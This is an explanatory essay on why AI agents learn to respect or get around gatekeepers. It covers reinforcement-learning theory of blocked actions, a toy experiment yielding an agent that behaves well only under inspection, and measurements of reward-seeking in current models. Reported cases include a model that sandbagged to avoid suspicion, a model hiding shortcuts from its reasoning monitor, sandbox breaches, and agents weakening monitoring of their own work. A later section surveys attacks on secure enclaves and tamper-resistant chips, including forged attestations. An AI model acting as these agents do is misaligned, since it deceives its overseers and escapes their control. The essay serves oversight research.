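How developers train an AI partly determines whether it keeps within a gatekeeper's limits or looks for ways past them. Many systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the AI so that actions that earn a high numerical reward become more likely. Suppose an agent earns more reward the faster a pump runs, and the gatekeeper, a box on the pump's cable, reduces every command above six bar to six. After a long training run, the agent might command six bar or less, still command seven every time, or have found a second valve that the box doesn't cover. The same reward and box can lead to any of these outcomes, depending on the training algorithm.

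### Adding the gate to the mathematics

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of states $s$ (the situations the agent can be in), actions $a$, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state. The model assumes that every action the agent chooses is carried out, which is false if a gate can block actions.

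Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, added one function to the model and called the result a modified-action Markov decision process. The function is

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which is the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without a gate, it simply equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. For a gate that rules out some actions and leaves the agent to pick among the rest, it becomes

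$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)/Z & \text{if } a \text{ is permitted} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of the permitted actions. If the pump agent chooses five bar 30% of the time, six bar 20% and seven bar 50%, a gate that forbids seven leaves $Z = 0.5$, so the pump receives five bar 60% of the time and six bar 40%.

The function depends on the whole policy, not just the current choice, so it can also describe a supervisor who first tests the agent elsewhere, or examines its neural network, and lets it act only if the result looks good.

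When a gate costs the agent reward, training can favour two kinds of response. Under an "adversarial state incentive", the algorithm favours policies that steer towards situations where the gate interferes less, for example by hiding from a supervisor, disabling an off switch or, as in the earlier example, using the uncovered valve. Under an "adversarial policy incentive", the algorithm favours policies that get past the gate in the current situation, by choosing actions that don't trigger it or by looking harmless to an inspector. This can be innocent despite the name, as when an agent asks for six bar because the box would cut seven anyway, but an agent that behaves well only during its factory inspection has responded to the same incentive. Both terms describe which policies the algorithm selects, and neither implies that the agent wants anything.

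### Which algorithms take the gate into account

The most direct way to train an agent is to look for the policy with the highest total reward on average. If the agent earns $R_0$ at the first step, $R_1$ at the second and so on, the total is

$$R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots$$

Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy, add up the reward each one earns, and move towards the best. That total includes the effect of everything the gate did, so both incentives apply.

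Q-learning, a standard algorithm, works with estimates instead. $Q(s,a)$ is an estimate of all the future reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The algorithm adjusts its estimates until they satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The "max" assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action when it gets there, whether or not the gate would allow it. $P_A$ appears nowhere in the equation, so the solution is the policy that would be best if the gate didn't exist. Q-learning is subject to neither incentive.

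Another algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action, and its response to the gate depends on which action that is. "Virtual Sarsa" draws the next action from the agent's own policy and ignores the gate, as Q-learning does. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action that came out of the gate:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

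This version accounts for what the gate will do later but not for how the gate will respond to the current choice. It therefore has an incentive to steer towards less supervised situations but none to disguise the current choice. In some environments its equations have no solution.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong published the earliest result of this kind in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which studies agents that someone occasionally interrupts. They showed that the interruptions don't affect the policy Q-learning eventually learns but do affect the one ordinary Sarsa learns, and they gave a modified version, "Safe Sarsa", that removes the effect. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result to gates that can respond to any feature of the policy.

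The theorem fits a supervisor who intervenes occasionally better than a gate that never fails, because Q-learning is guaranteed to reach its solution only if the agent keeps experiencing every action in every state. A gate that always blocks seven bar prevents that. If the algorithm learns only from the pressures the pump receives, its estimate for seven bar never changes from its starting value. If that value is high, the agent will keep requesting seven bar indefinitely.

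### An agent that behaves well only in the test

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment to show how the algorithms differ. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward. In simulation, the reward is 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Aborting gives a reward of −3.

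When the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation, but never what the agent is about to do in reality. If the policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor changes the agent's real action to an abort.

The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times, for 10 million steps each time, and all 100 runs of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The expected reward per episode follows from the rules. The table adds an honest agent for comparison.

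| Agent | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
| Honest agent | Reality | Completes | Completes | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |

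Q-learning does so badly because it estimates the value of choosing reality as if the exploit were available there. Leaving out the discount, its estimate is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 for reality and only 1.2 for the simulation. It then receives −2.6 on average. No amount of further training corrects the mistake, because the algorithm attributes the low reward to the abort and not to the choice that led to it.

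Empirical Sarsa learns that reality ends in an abort, so it goes to the simulation, where nobody checks. It doesn't learn that exploiting in the simulation gets it caught in reality. It chooses its action in the simulation using only the rewards available there, which are 1 for exploiting and 0 for completing the task.

Evolution strategies score each policy by its total reward, so they do find the connection. The resulting agent gives up a point on the rare occasions when it lands in the simulation, and it passes every inspection. It then exploits the flaw every time in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this with the "treacherous turn", philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well until misbehaving is safe. In the experiment, selection for total reward was enough to produce this behavior, without the agent needing to understand that it was deceiving anyone.

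None of the algorithms found the honest policy, which received less reward than the deceptive one. An algorithm that responds to supervision would have learned the honest policy only if the supervisor had also checked the real action or if the reward had contained no flaw.

### Ignoring a gate is different from respecting it

An agent trained by Q-learning has no reason to attack its gate, which is useful, but it also has no reason to stay within the gate's limits. If the supervisor in the experiment left, the agent would start exploiting the flaw in the next episode, without any new training, and would earn the 2.8 it had expected. On the pump, the same kind of agent would keep sending commands for seven bar to the box, and if the box failed, the next command would get through.

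Langlois and Everitt nevertheless argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be the best of the four for a supervisor, because agents trained with them are caught constantly, which shows people that the reward is flawed. The agent trained with evolution strategies is never caught, so the supervisor learns nothing from it. Frequent blocks may therefore mean that the gate is working and the agent is transparent, while a gate that never blocks may have either an honest agent behind it or one that has learned to work around it.

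Two small grid worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike and colleagues, show another drawback of indifference to the gate. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random and it struggles to reach the goal.

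| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm handles both the off switch and the whisky correctly. The two are mathematically the same, since each replaces the action the agent chose with another. An algorithm that overlooks such changes leaves the off switch alone but drinks the whisky, while one that anticipates them avoids the whisky but also avoids the supervisor. A robot that leaves its gate alone only because it overlooks these changes would also fail to avoid actions that damage its own motor.

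A designer can sometimes avoid the dilemma by choosing what the algorithm counts as the agent's action. If the log records the move the drunken agent tried to make, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. For the off switch, the designer can instead log what the agent actually did after the supervisor stepped in, and Q-learning will continue to ignore the supervisor. This works only when the change to the action depends on the agent's choice in its current state, so it can't be done for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

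### What the training log records

The choice between recording attempts and recording outcomes also arises in shielded reinforcement learning, the branch of research closest to the gate on the pump. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shield as a logical component that stops a learning agent from taking actions that break a formally stated safety rule. It needs a model of the environment and computes, for each action, the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

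$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

Here $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest achievable probability of a violation starting from the next state. Suppose opening a valve is harmless nine times out of ten, but one time in ten it results in a state where even the best handling leads to a violation 30% of the time. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, so a shield with a 5% threshold would allow the action. If every available action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

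A "pre-shield" gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A "post-shield" waits for the choice and replaces it if necessary, as the car's controller does when it reduces a steering angle. With a post-shield, the developers have to decide how to record a replaced action, such as when the agent chooses seven bar, the shield sends six to the pump, and the reward is 6.

- **Recording the executed action** ("six bar earned 6") teaches the agent the value of six and nothing about seven. If the agent is a neural network that has seen five bar earn 5 and six bar earn 6, it may well guess that seven would earn 7, and keep asking for it.
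- **Recording the proposed action** ("seven bar earned 6") teaches the agent that asking for seven is worth exactly as much as asking for six. It has no reason to prefer the permitted command. But if the shield ever misses a seven, the extra reward goes to the habit of asking for it.
- **Recording the proposed action with a penalty** ("seven bar earned 5") teaches the agent to ask for six. It also rewards the agent for any other way of avoiding the penalty, such as a command that the shield fails to recognise as seven bar.

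The arithmetic of these updates suggests that, in every case, a safe record behind the shield is a poor guide to what the agent would do if someone removed the shield after training. An agent that learned from executed actions might send seven bar at once. An agent that learned without a penalty would have no preference between six and seven. An agent that had learned to avoid the penalty would keep asking for six unless someone trained it further. The first time it tried seven during further training, it would earn more, and the habit would begin to weaken. After training with a pre-shield, behaviour would be even harder to predict, because the agent never chose a forbidden action and so learned nothing about one.

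Training an agent against a learned filter is riskier than training it against a fixed rule, because a learned filter has weak spots the agent can find. Langlois and Everitt cite *Trial without Error* (2018), in which Saunders and colleagues trained an agent whose actions passed through a learned filter, and the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter. The judges that would have to recognise a forged invoice are also learned filters.

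Developers can also build a safety limit into the training objective itself. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the standard method, in which the agent maximises its reward while a measured cost, such as the number of times the pressure goes too high, stays below a limit $d$ on average. The algorithm puts a price $\lambda$ on the cost and trains the agent on

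$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$$

The penalty rises when the agent goes over its limit and falls when it stays well under. At a penalty of 2, the agent will still exceed six bar whenever doing so adds more than 2 to its reward. An agent allowed one violation per thousand hours can meet its target and still burst the pipe once every thousand hours. Training of this kind only discourages violations, and some pressure limits need enforcement that makes violations impossible. Kushwaha and colleagues note that requirements that must hold at every moment are hard to learn, and that engineers often enforce them with an outside filter.

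### Which of these does language-model training resemble?

The agents in these experiments are tiny programs that learn to move around a few squares. The agents that people want to put behind gatekeepers are mostly large language models, and developers train those differently. Oakland University's *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a lecture page, describes a common method. The model writes a group of 16 to 64 answers to the same problem, and a program gives each correct answer a reward $r$ of 1 and each wrong one 0. The algorithm then compares each answer with the group's average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

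$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A positive score makes everything the model wrote in that answer more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely.

This method looks more like evolution strategies than Q-learning. It scores whole attempts by their results, contains no "max" over actions that the gate might have blocked, and updates the model on what it wrote, not on what a gate let through. If a gate was active during training, its effects are already part of the score. Such training therefore seems likely to adapt to a gate instead of ignoring it, but this is an inference from the form of the algorithm. Langlois and Everitt's results concern what small systems reach in the limit, and they didn't study language models.

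The formula also suggests that the danger is greatest when a gate wrongly blocks ordinary work during training, because that concentrates the reward on whatever gets around the gate. Suppose that 8 of 16 attempts succeed, and one of them does so by going around the gate. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so all eight, including the evasive one, score +1. If the gate is instead so strict that every honest attempt fails and only the evasive one succeeds, the average falls to 0.0625, the standard deviation falls to about 0.24, and the evasive attempt scores about +3.9.

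Training can reinforce a workaround only after the model happens to try it. If a workaround turns up in one attempt out of 1,000, a group of 16 attempts has about a 1.6% chance of containing one. About 160 groups in a run of 10,000 would contain one, so a long run gives the algorithm many opportunities to reinforce it. Checking the training attempts for successes that bypassed the gate, and giving them no reward, would remove much of the pressure to avoid the gate, as long as the checkers found them.

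A gate that was present in training also differs from one added afterwards. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. For example, if someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat carries on as before, though its designers would have built a different one had they known. They argue that in most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process likewise adapts to a change but the finished policy doesn't.

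Adding the gate after training would solve the problem if language models could adapt only during training, but a language-model agent reads the gate's refusals and can respond to them within the same task. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the agent switched file-writing tools without any retraining, because general training in solving problems had already taught it to try something else. Adding the gate late prevents the model from adapting to the gate's specific weak points during training, but the gate must still be designed for a model that may try to get around it.

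### Evidence from current models

The most direct measurement of how reinforcement learning affects a large model's attitude towards its overseers comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, and OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether models do what their developers intend or what they believe the grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's output, which in the study's definition includes a monitor that watches the model in use. The two kinds of model normally look identical because the intended behaviour usually earns the reward.

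To separate them, the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader likes a certain feature and the developer dislikes it, and the other copy learned the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the copies should behave differently. For a feature $f$, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader likes } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader dislikes } f)$$

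with the developer's preference always opposed to the grader's. The researchers taught the models through documents instead of telling them in the prompt, because capable models often recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

Researchers applied the method to copies saved at different stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

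| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

As training went on, the models also sided more with the grader on harmless features, such as a preference for one style of loop in a program. The gap between two other authorities, such as users and the developer, changed much less, so the training seems to have increased attention to the grader in particular rather than obedience in general. The method also passed a check on models with known habits. Deliberately training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points.

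These copies of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The documents themselves also seem to have affected honesty. At the early stage, both copies broke their promises less often than the original model had, perhaps because so much of the text was about honesty. The gap between the copies is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

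Other models may respond differently. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. vigji, who did the work while taking a training course, didn't find the effect. So this kind of training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking, at least in the amount and variety that Olmo received.

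The variety of training environments may be one factor. A habit that works in only one environment earns reward only there, while a system that works out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which enough variety makes this second strategy, reward-seeking, dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on real models. It also predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments. If many of those environments contain gates, finding out what a gate lets through would be such a strategy.

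A model may therefore satisfy a gatekeeper's check without serving the purpose behind it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary of their study, warns that a model may keep its promises only because it infers that someone is grading honesty, and may stop once it thinks nobody is monitoring it. The study also cites a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model that closely resembles the agent from evolution strategies. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

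*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a related effect in a Google training run, where a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, which made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. A developer who punished a model for every action that a gate blocked would run a similar risk, because the model could learn to avoid blocks without giving up the harmful actions.

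### Can training make a model stay inside its limits?

Anthropic got more encouraging results when it tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated area that the model is supposed to stay in. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Few other published figures show as directly whether a model will respect a barrier it could get past.

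The improvement is large, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Højmark and colleagues' results give a reason for concern, because a model that follows its grader would behave best when it suspected a test. A breach rate of 3.1% is also still high for a barrier, since an operator who ran 1,000 jobs like these would have about 31 breaches.

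How developers train a model to behave well seems to affect how far that behaviour carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases similar to a particular test, which improved scores on that test but not results in separate audits. Training a model on a quite different task, advising people on ethical dilemmas, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. This suggests that a model trained on the reasons for having limits is more likely to respect an unfamiliar gatekeeper than one trained only on examples of blocked commands, which may learn only what one gatekeeper blocks. The experiments didn't test this directly.

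OpenAI has tried to train for such traits more generally, including corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the approach with open models. It worked with GPT-OSS-20B, where the benefits carried over to new subjects and made the model harder to corrupt with hostile role-play. The results were much weaker with other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

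Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is more pessimistic. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found both good and poor generalization, and it means that a developer can't assume training will generalize well. In the two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work.

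### How much a gate gains from a well-trained model

Good training helps a gate by giving it fewer harmful actions to catch. Suppose an AI attempts something harmful in 39 of every 100 jobs, and the gate misses 1% of the attempts. Harm then gets through in 0.39 jobs per 100. If training cuts the attempts to 3 per 100 and the gate still misses 1%, the figure falls to 0.03, compared with 3 for training without a gate.

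The calculation fails if the model was trained against the gate. In the worst case, training removes every attempt the gate would have caught and leaves the ones it would have missed. Attempts then fall by 99%, from 39 to 0.39. The gate's log is empty and the model looks almost perfectly behaved, but the same amount of harm gets through as before.

A developer can tell these cases apart only with a check that played no part in training, such as a second gate with different rules or human review of a random sample of the actions the first gate allowed. The developer should also keep the gate's verdicts out of the reward where possible, and make sure that the training tasks have honest solutions the gate will accept. Without a penalty for blocked actions, however, the model may keep proposing them, which slows the work and takes up reviewers' time. But the blocks also show people what the model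 is trying to do, which a model trained to avoid them might hide.

Training can't replace the gate. It changes how likely a model is to send a command for seven bar, but without a gate, any such command will still reach the pump. No one can certify that a large neural network will never send one. A fixed limit on the pump's cable holds whether the model is honest, mistaken or manipulated by someone else's text. An engineer should therefore keep the gate in place even after a year with no blocked commands.

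## How well does the hardware withstand the people who own it?

The proof for the car's gate assumes that the AI attacks only through software and networks. That assumption fails when the gate sits in the building of a company or state that doesn't want it. With no deadline and nobody watching, the owner can open the case, attach instruments to the wires, or buy spare chips and ruin one after another while learning how to open the next.

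Petrie and Aarne point out that how much protection a gate needs depends partly on whether its owner needs to hide tampering. A seal that shows damage may deter a company under regular inspection, but it won't deter a state that has openly left a treaty. To constrain that state, the chip has to stop working before anyone can disable the gate.

### Seals, meshes and self-destruction

The strongest enclosures can detect someone cutting into them. A conductor winds through the walls, and a circuit inside continuously measures its resistance or capacitance. Cutting through a wall changes the reading, and the circuit triggers a response. Other sensors detect radiation, laser light and unusual voltages or temperatures. A battery keeps the circuit and sensors running if someone unplugs the machine.

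A physically unclonable function works without a battery. The device computes its secret key from tiny irregularities in its own structure, such as the electrical properties of the mesh in the wall, so it doesn't have to store the key. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the next computation gives the wrong key, and the device can no longer sign attestations or decrypt its data. But the computation can take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. Losing the key also doesn't stop a chip unless the chip needs something that the key decrypts, such as its firmware, to run. If one employee of the manufacturer leaked that firmware, owners could use it on every chip of the same kind.

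Erasing the secrets when sensors detect a break-in protects a model's parameters from a thief. It does less against an owner who only wants the chip's computing power. To stop such an owner, Petrie and Aarne describe ways to destroy the chip. Charged capacitors, which engineers could add to existing products, could apply a damaging voltage to it. Antifuses, tiny switches that close permanently, could disable it from within, but designers would have to spread them through the chip from the start. A more experimental option is a reactive powder that burns the critical parts.

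False alarms would be expensive. If one chip in 1,000 destroyed itself by mistake each year, an owner of 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would lose $3 million a year. Cooling is also difficult. NVIDIA's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or coolant through without letting tools in. Enclosing a whole rack is easier than enclosing each chip, but then nobody can replace a broken chip without opening the enclosure, and one successful break-in exposes the whole rack.

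Petrie's off-switch relies on redundancy instead of a wall. Suppose an attacker can disable one security block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time. If a chip has 10,000 blocks and the attempts are independent, the chance of disabling them all is

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005$$

or about one in 22,000. Independence is the weak point of this calculation. A stolen signing key or a mistake in a shared design would open many blocks at once, hence Petrie's mix of block types.

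Seals and cameras are cheaper, and nuclear inspectors have long used both. Neither prevents tampering, and attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. But an owner would have to tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips to gain much, and Petrie and Aarne think that would be hard to hide. They also suggest that each device send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any device that stops sending it.

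### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

Buyers of security hardware often ask for a certificate under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for products that store keys and perform encryption. Accredited laboratories test each product against one of four levels. The physical requirements are roughly these:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show tampering |
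| 3 | A strong enclosure; the device erases its keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | A protective envelope that detects penetration from any side and triggers erasure, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. All four are small security devices, and nobody has shown that the same protection works for an AI chip that gives off a kilowatt of heat.

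A certificate also applies only to the module that the laboratory tested. If a regulator keeps its signing keys in a level 4 device, the keys will be hard to steal, but the chips that receive the licences are no better protected. A certified module can still have flaws that the tests didn't look for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a graduate student who broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module with a laptop in 2020, despite the module's high security certification.

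### What researchers broke in 2025 and 2026

The enclaves in ordinary cloud servers have much weaker physical protection than a level 4 device. They rely mainly on encrypting the memory outside the processor. Intel's versions are SGX, for single programs, and TDX, for whole virtual machines. AMD's version is SEV-SNP. Researchers have defeated all three with cheap equipment.

In 2025, a team at KU Leuven extracted sensitive information from protected servers with Battering RAM, a device that cost less than 50 euros but worked only on an older type of memory. Later that year, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) broke servers with the current type for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. By September 2026 the parts cost $159, according to *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). That figure excludes labour and research, but the team published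 its designs, so the next attacker won't have to repeat the research.

The same month, *Mior* (2026) presented an attack on SEV-SNP that needs no physical access. For comparison, Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes an attack on a small Raspberry Pi processor with built-in defences against tampering.

| Source | Product | What the attacker needed | Equipment | Result |
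|---|---|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven | Cloud servers with older memory | Limited physical access | Under €50 | Extracted protected data |
| Chuang and colleagues | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Extracted secret keys; forged Intel attestations |
| De Meulemeester and colleagues | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | $159 | On TDX, read protected memory and forged attestations |
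| *Mior* | SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software | None | Read and changed protected memory; forged attestations |
| Ledger Donjon | RP2350 processor | Physical access and destructive preparation | About $250,000 | Recovered a stored secret |

For a gatekeeper, the forged attestations matter more than the stolen data. A company could run its model without an approved filter and send a regulator a correctly signed report saying the filter was in place. With the Intel key that Chuang and colleagues extracted, an attacker can sign such reports for any number of unprotected machines. The key from one compromised server could therefore be used to forge reports for a whole data centre until someone noticed and cancelled it.

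The problem extends to AI chips, because NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on an enclave in the server's main processor. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer, while their own work ran unprotected. NVIDIA's chips also keep a model's parameters unencrypted in their own memory. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the hardware controls which programs may read that memory, but encrypting it would cause a prohibitive slowdown. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would use 11% of the chip's computing power, which suggests that the obstacle is more commercial than technical. This memory is in the same package as the chip, so it should be harder to reach than the memory modules in the other attacks.

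The manufacturers don't dispute the results, but they consider physical attacks outside what their products promise to prevent. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's position unchanged. In its response to two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) advised customers to check the physical security of the machines they trust, and recommended a stronger encryption mode available on newer processors. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would stop an attacker from tampering with other people's virtual machines. It would not stop an attacker from forging an attestation for their own virtual machine, which an owner would want to do to evade a gatekeeper.

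In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are meant to withstand. The manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for a bank that rents a server and trusts the cloud company's guards, but it doesn't help a regulator who distrusts the cloud company itself. Since TEE.fail, some blockchain projects have accepted attestations only from machines in known, secure data centres, a remedy with the same limitation. Research on AI attestation often shares the manufacturers' assumption. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving properties of AI models, treats the NVIDIA hardware as trusted and leaves physical attacks out of scope.

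The memory encryption that Chuang and colleagues defeated is built into the processor, so an update can't repair it and better protection will require new hardware. AMD has started on this for at least some of its products. After researchers read secrets from one of its older reprogrammable chips through the back of the silicon, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* recommended sealed enclosures to customers who face such attacks. In November 2026 the company was building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon, according to Amir (2026) in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*.

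### Why AI chips are especially hard to secure

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are robust, partly because of the industry's record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. NVIDIA had no programme to reward people who report flaws, and companies that do have one seldom pay more than $100,000. Petrie's off-switch, by contrast, is meant to withstand a secret project with a billion-dollar budget.

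Buyers want fast chips, but security checks slow them down and delay their release. A separate security region on the chip would be easier to protect, but leading AI chips lack one and instead run security functions on a processor that also handles many other tasks. The chip's designer or manufacturer may also be in a country that the inspecting side distrusts, and the chip's owner controls everything around it.

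Hardware mistakes are also very expensive to correct. Software companies can send out a patch, but a flaw in a chip's circuits usually stays until someone replaces the chip. NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. At $30,000 each, replacing that many would cost nearly $120 billion.

Protection against a device's owner can improve. In the early 2010s, iPhone users could easily remove Apple's software restrictions, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update. Baker and colleagues allow that existing AI chips may turn out to be secure enough.

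The flexHEG designers would move the checks to a separate guarantee processor. It can be small, slow and simple, and its designers can publish the plans without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. A flawed guarantee processor would also cost far less to replace than the AI chip, unless a sealed enclosure contains both. Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so it can tolerate the loss of a few. If a specialist team needed a week to unlock each chip, unlocking 10,000 would take it 192 years. Petrie adds that the circuits on advanced chips are too fine for most common chip-editing tools to resolve.

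That reasoning is sound for attacks that must be repeated on every chip, but it doesn't cover a forged licence or a flaw hidden at the factory, which would work on all of them. Nobody has yet built either design at full scale and invited experts to attack it. Petrie and Aarne themselves think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they can't estimate what each further device would cost. An interdisciplinary workshop reached a similar view. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against attackers up to and including states among the problems that still need research.

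### Who holds the signing keys

Owners also have reasons to fear the gate. Whoever controls the signing keys could refuse to renew a rival's licences, or could sign firmware that copies the rival's data. A gate that owners cannot remove makes both abuses harder to escape. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use such hardware for surveillance and to suppress legitimate activity.

If an accident destroyed every copy of the keys for Petrie's off-switch, the chips would stop permanently, so he recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions. But each backup gives thieves another target. Splitting the keys among several parties makes theft harder but lets a few of them, acting together, block renewals.

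Baker and colleagues suggest that a state approve its own licences using a small, known set of its own chips, while a rival monitors all communication with those chips. This would make it difficult to secretly license a hidden data centre, but the rival couldn't block a licence or switch anything off. If it saw a violation, it could only protest. Baker and colleagues also propose keeping monitoring devices off the internet, so that no outsider can send a command to thousands of them at once.

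Sharing keys doesn't reveal a backdoor that the manufacturer has built in. To find one, the parties could publish the design, pick finished chips at random and compare scans of them with the plans. If 1% of the chips contained an altered circuit, a random sample of 300 would include at least one with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

The scan would still have to be good enough to reveal the alteration. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, so that a backdoor in one isn't enough to change the result.

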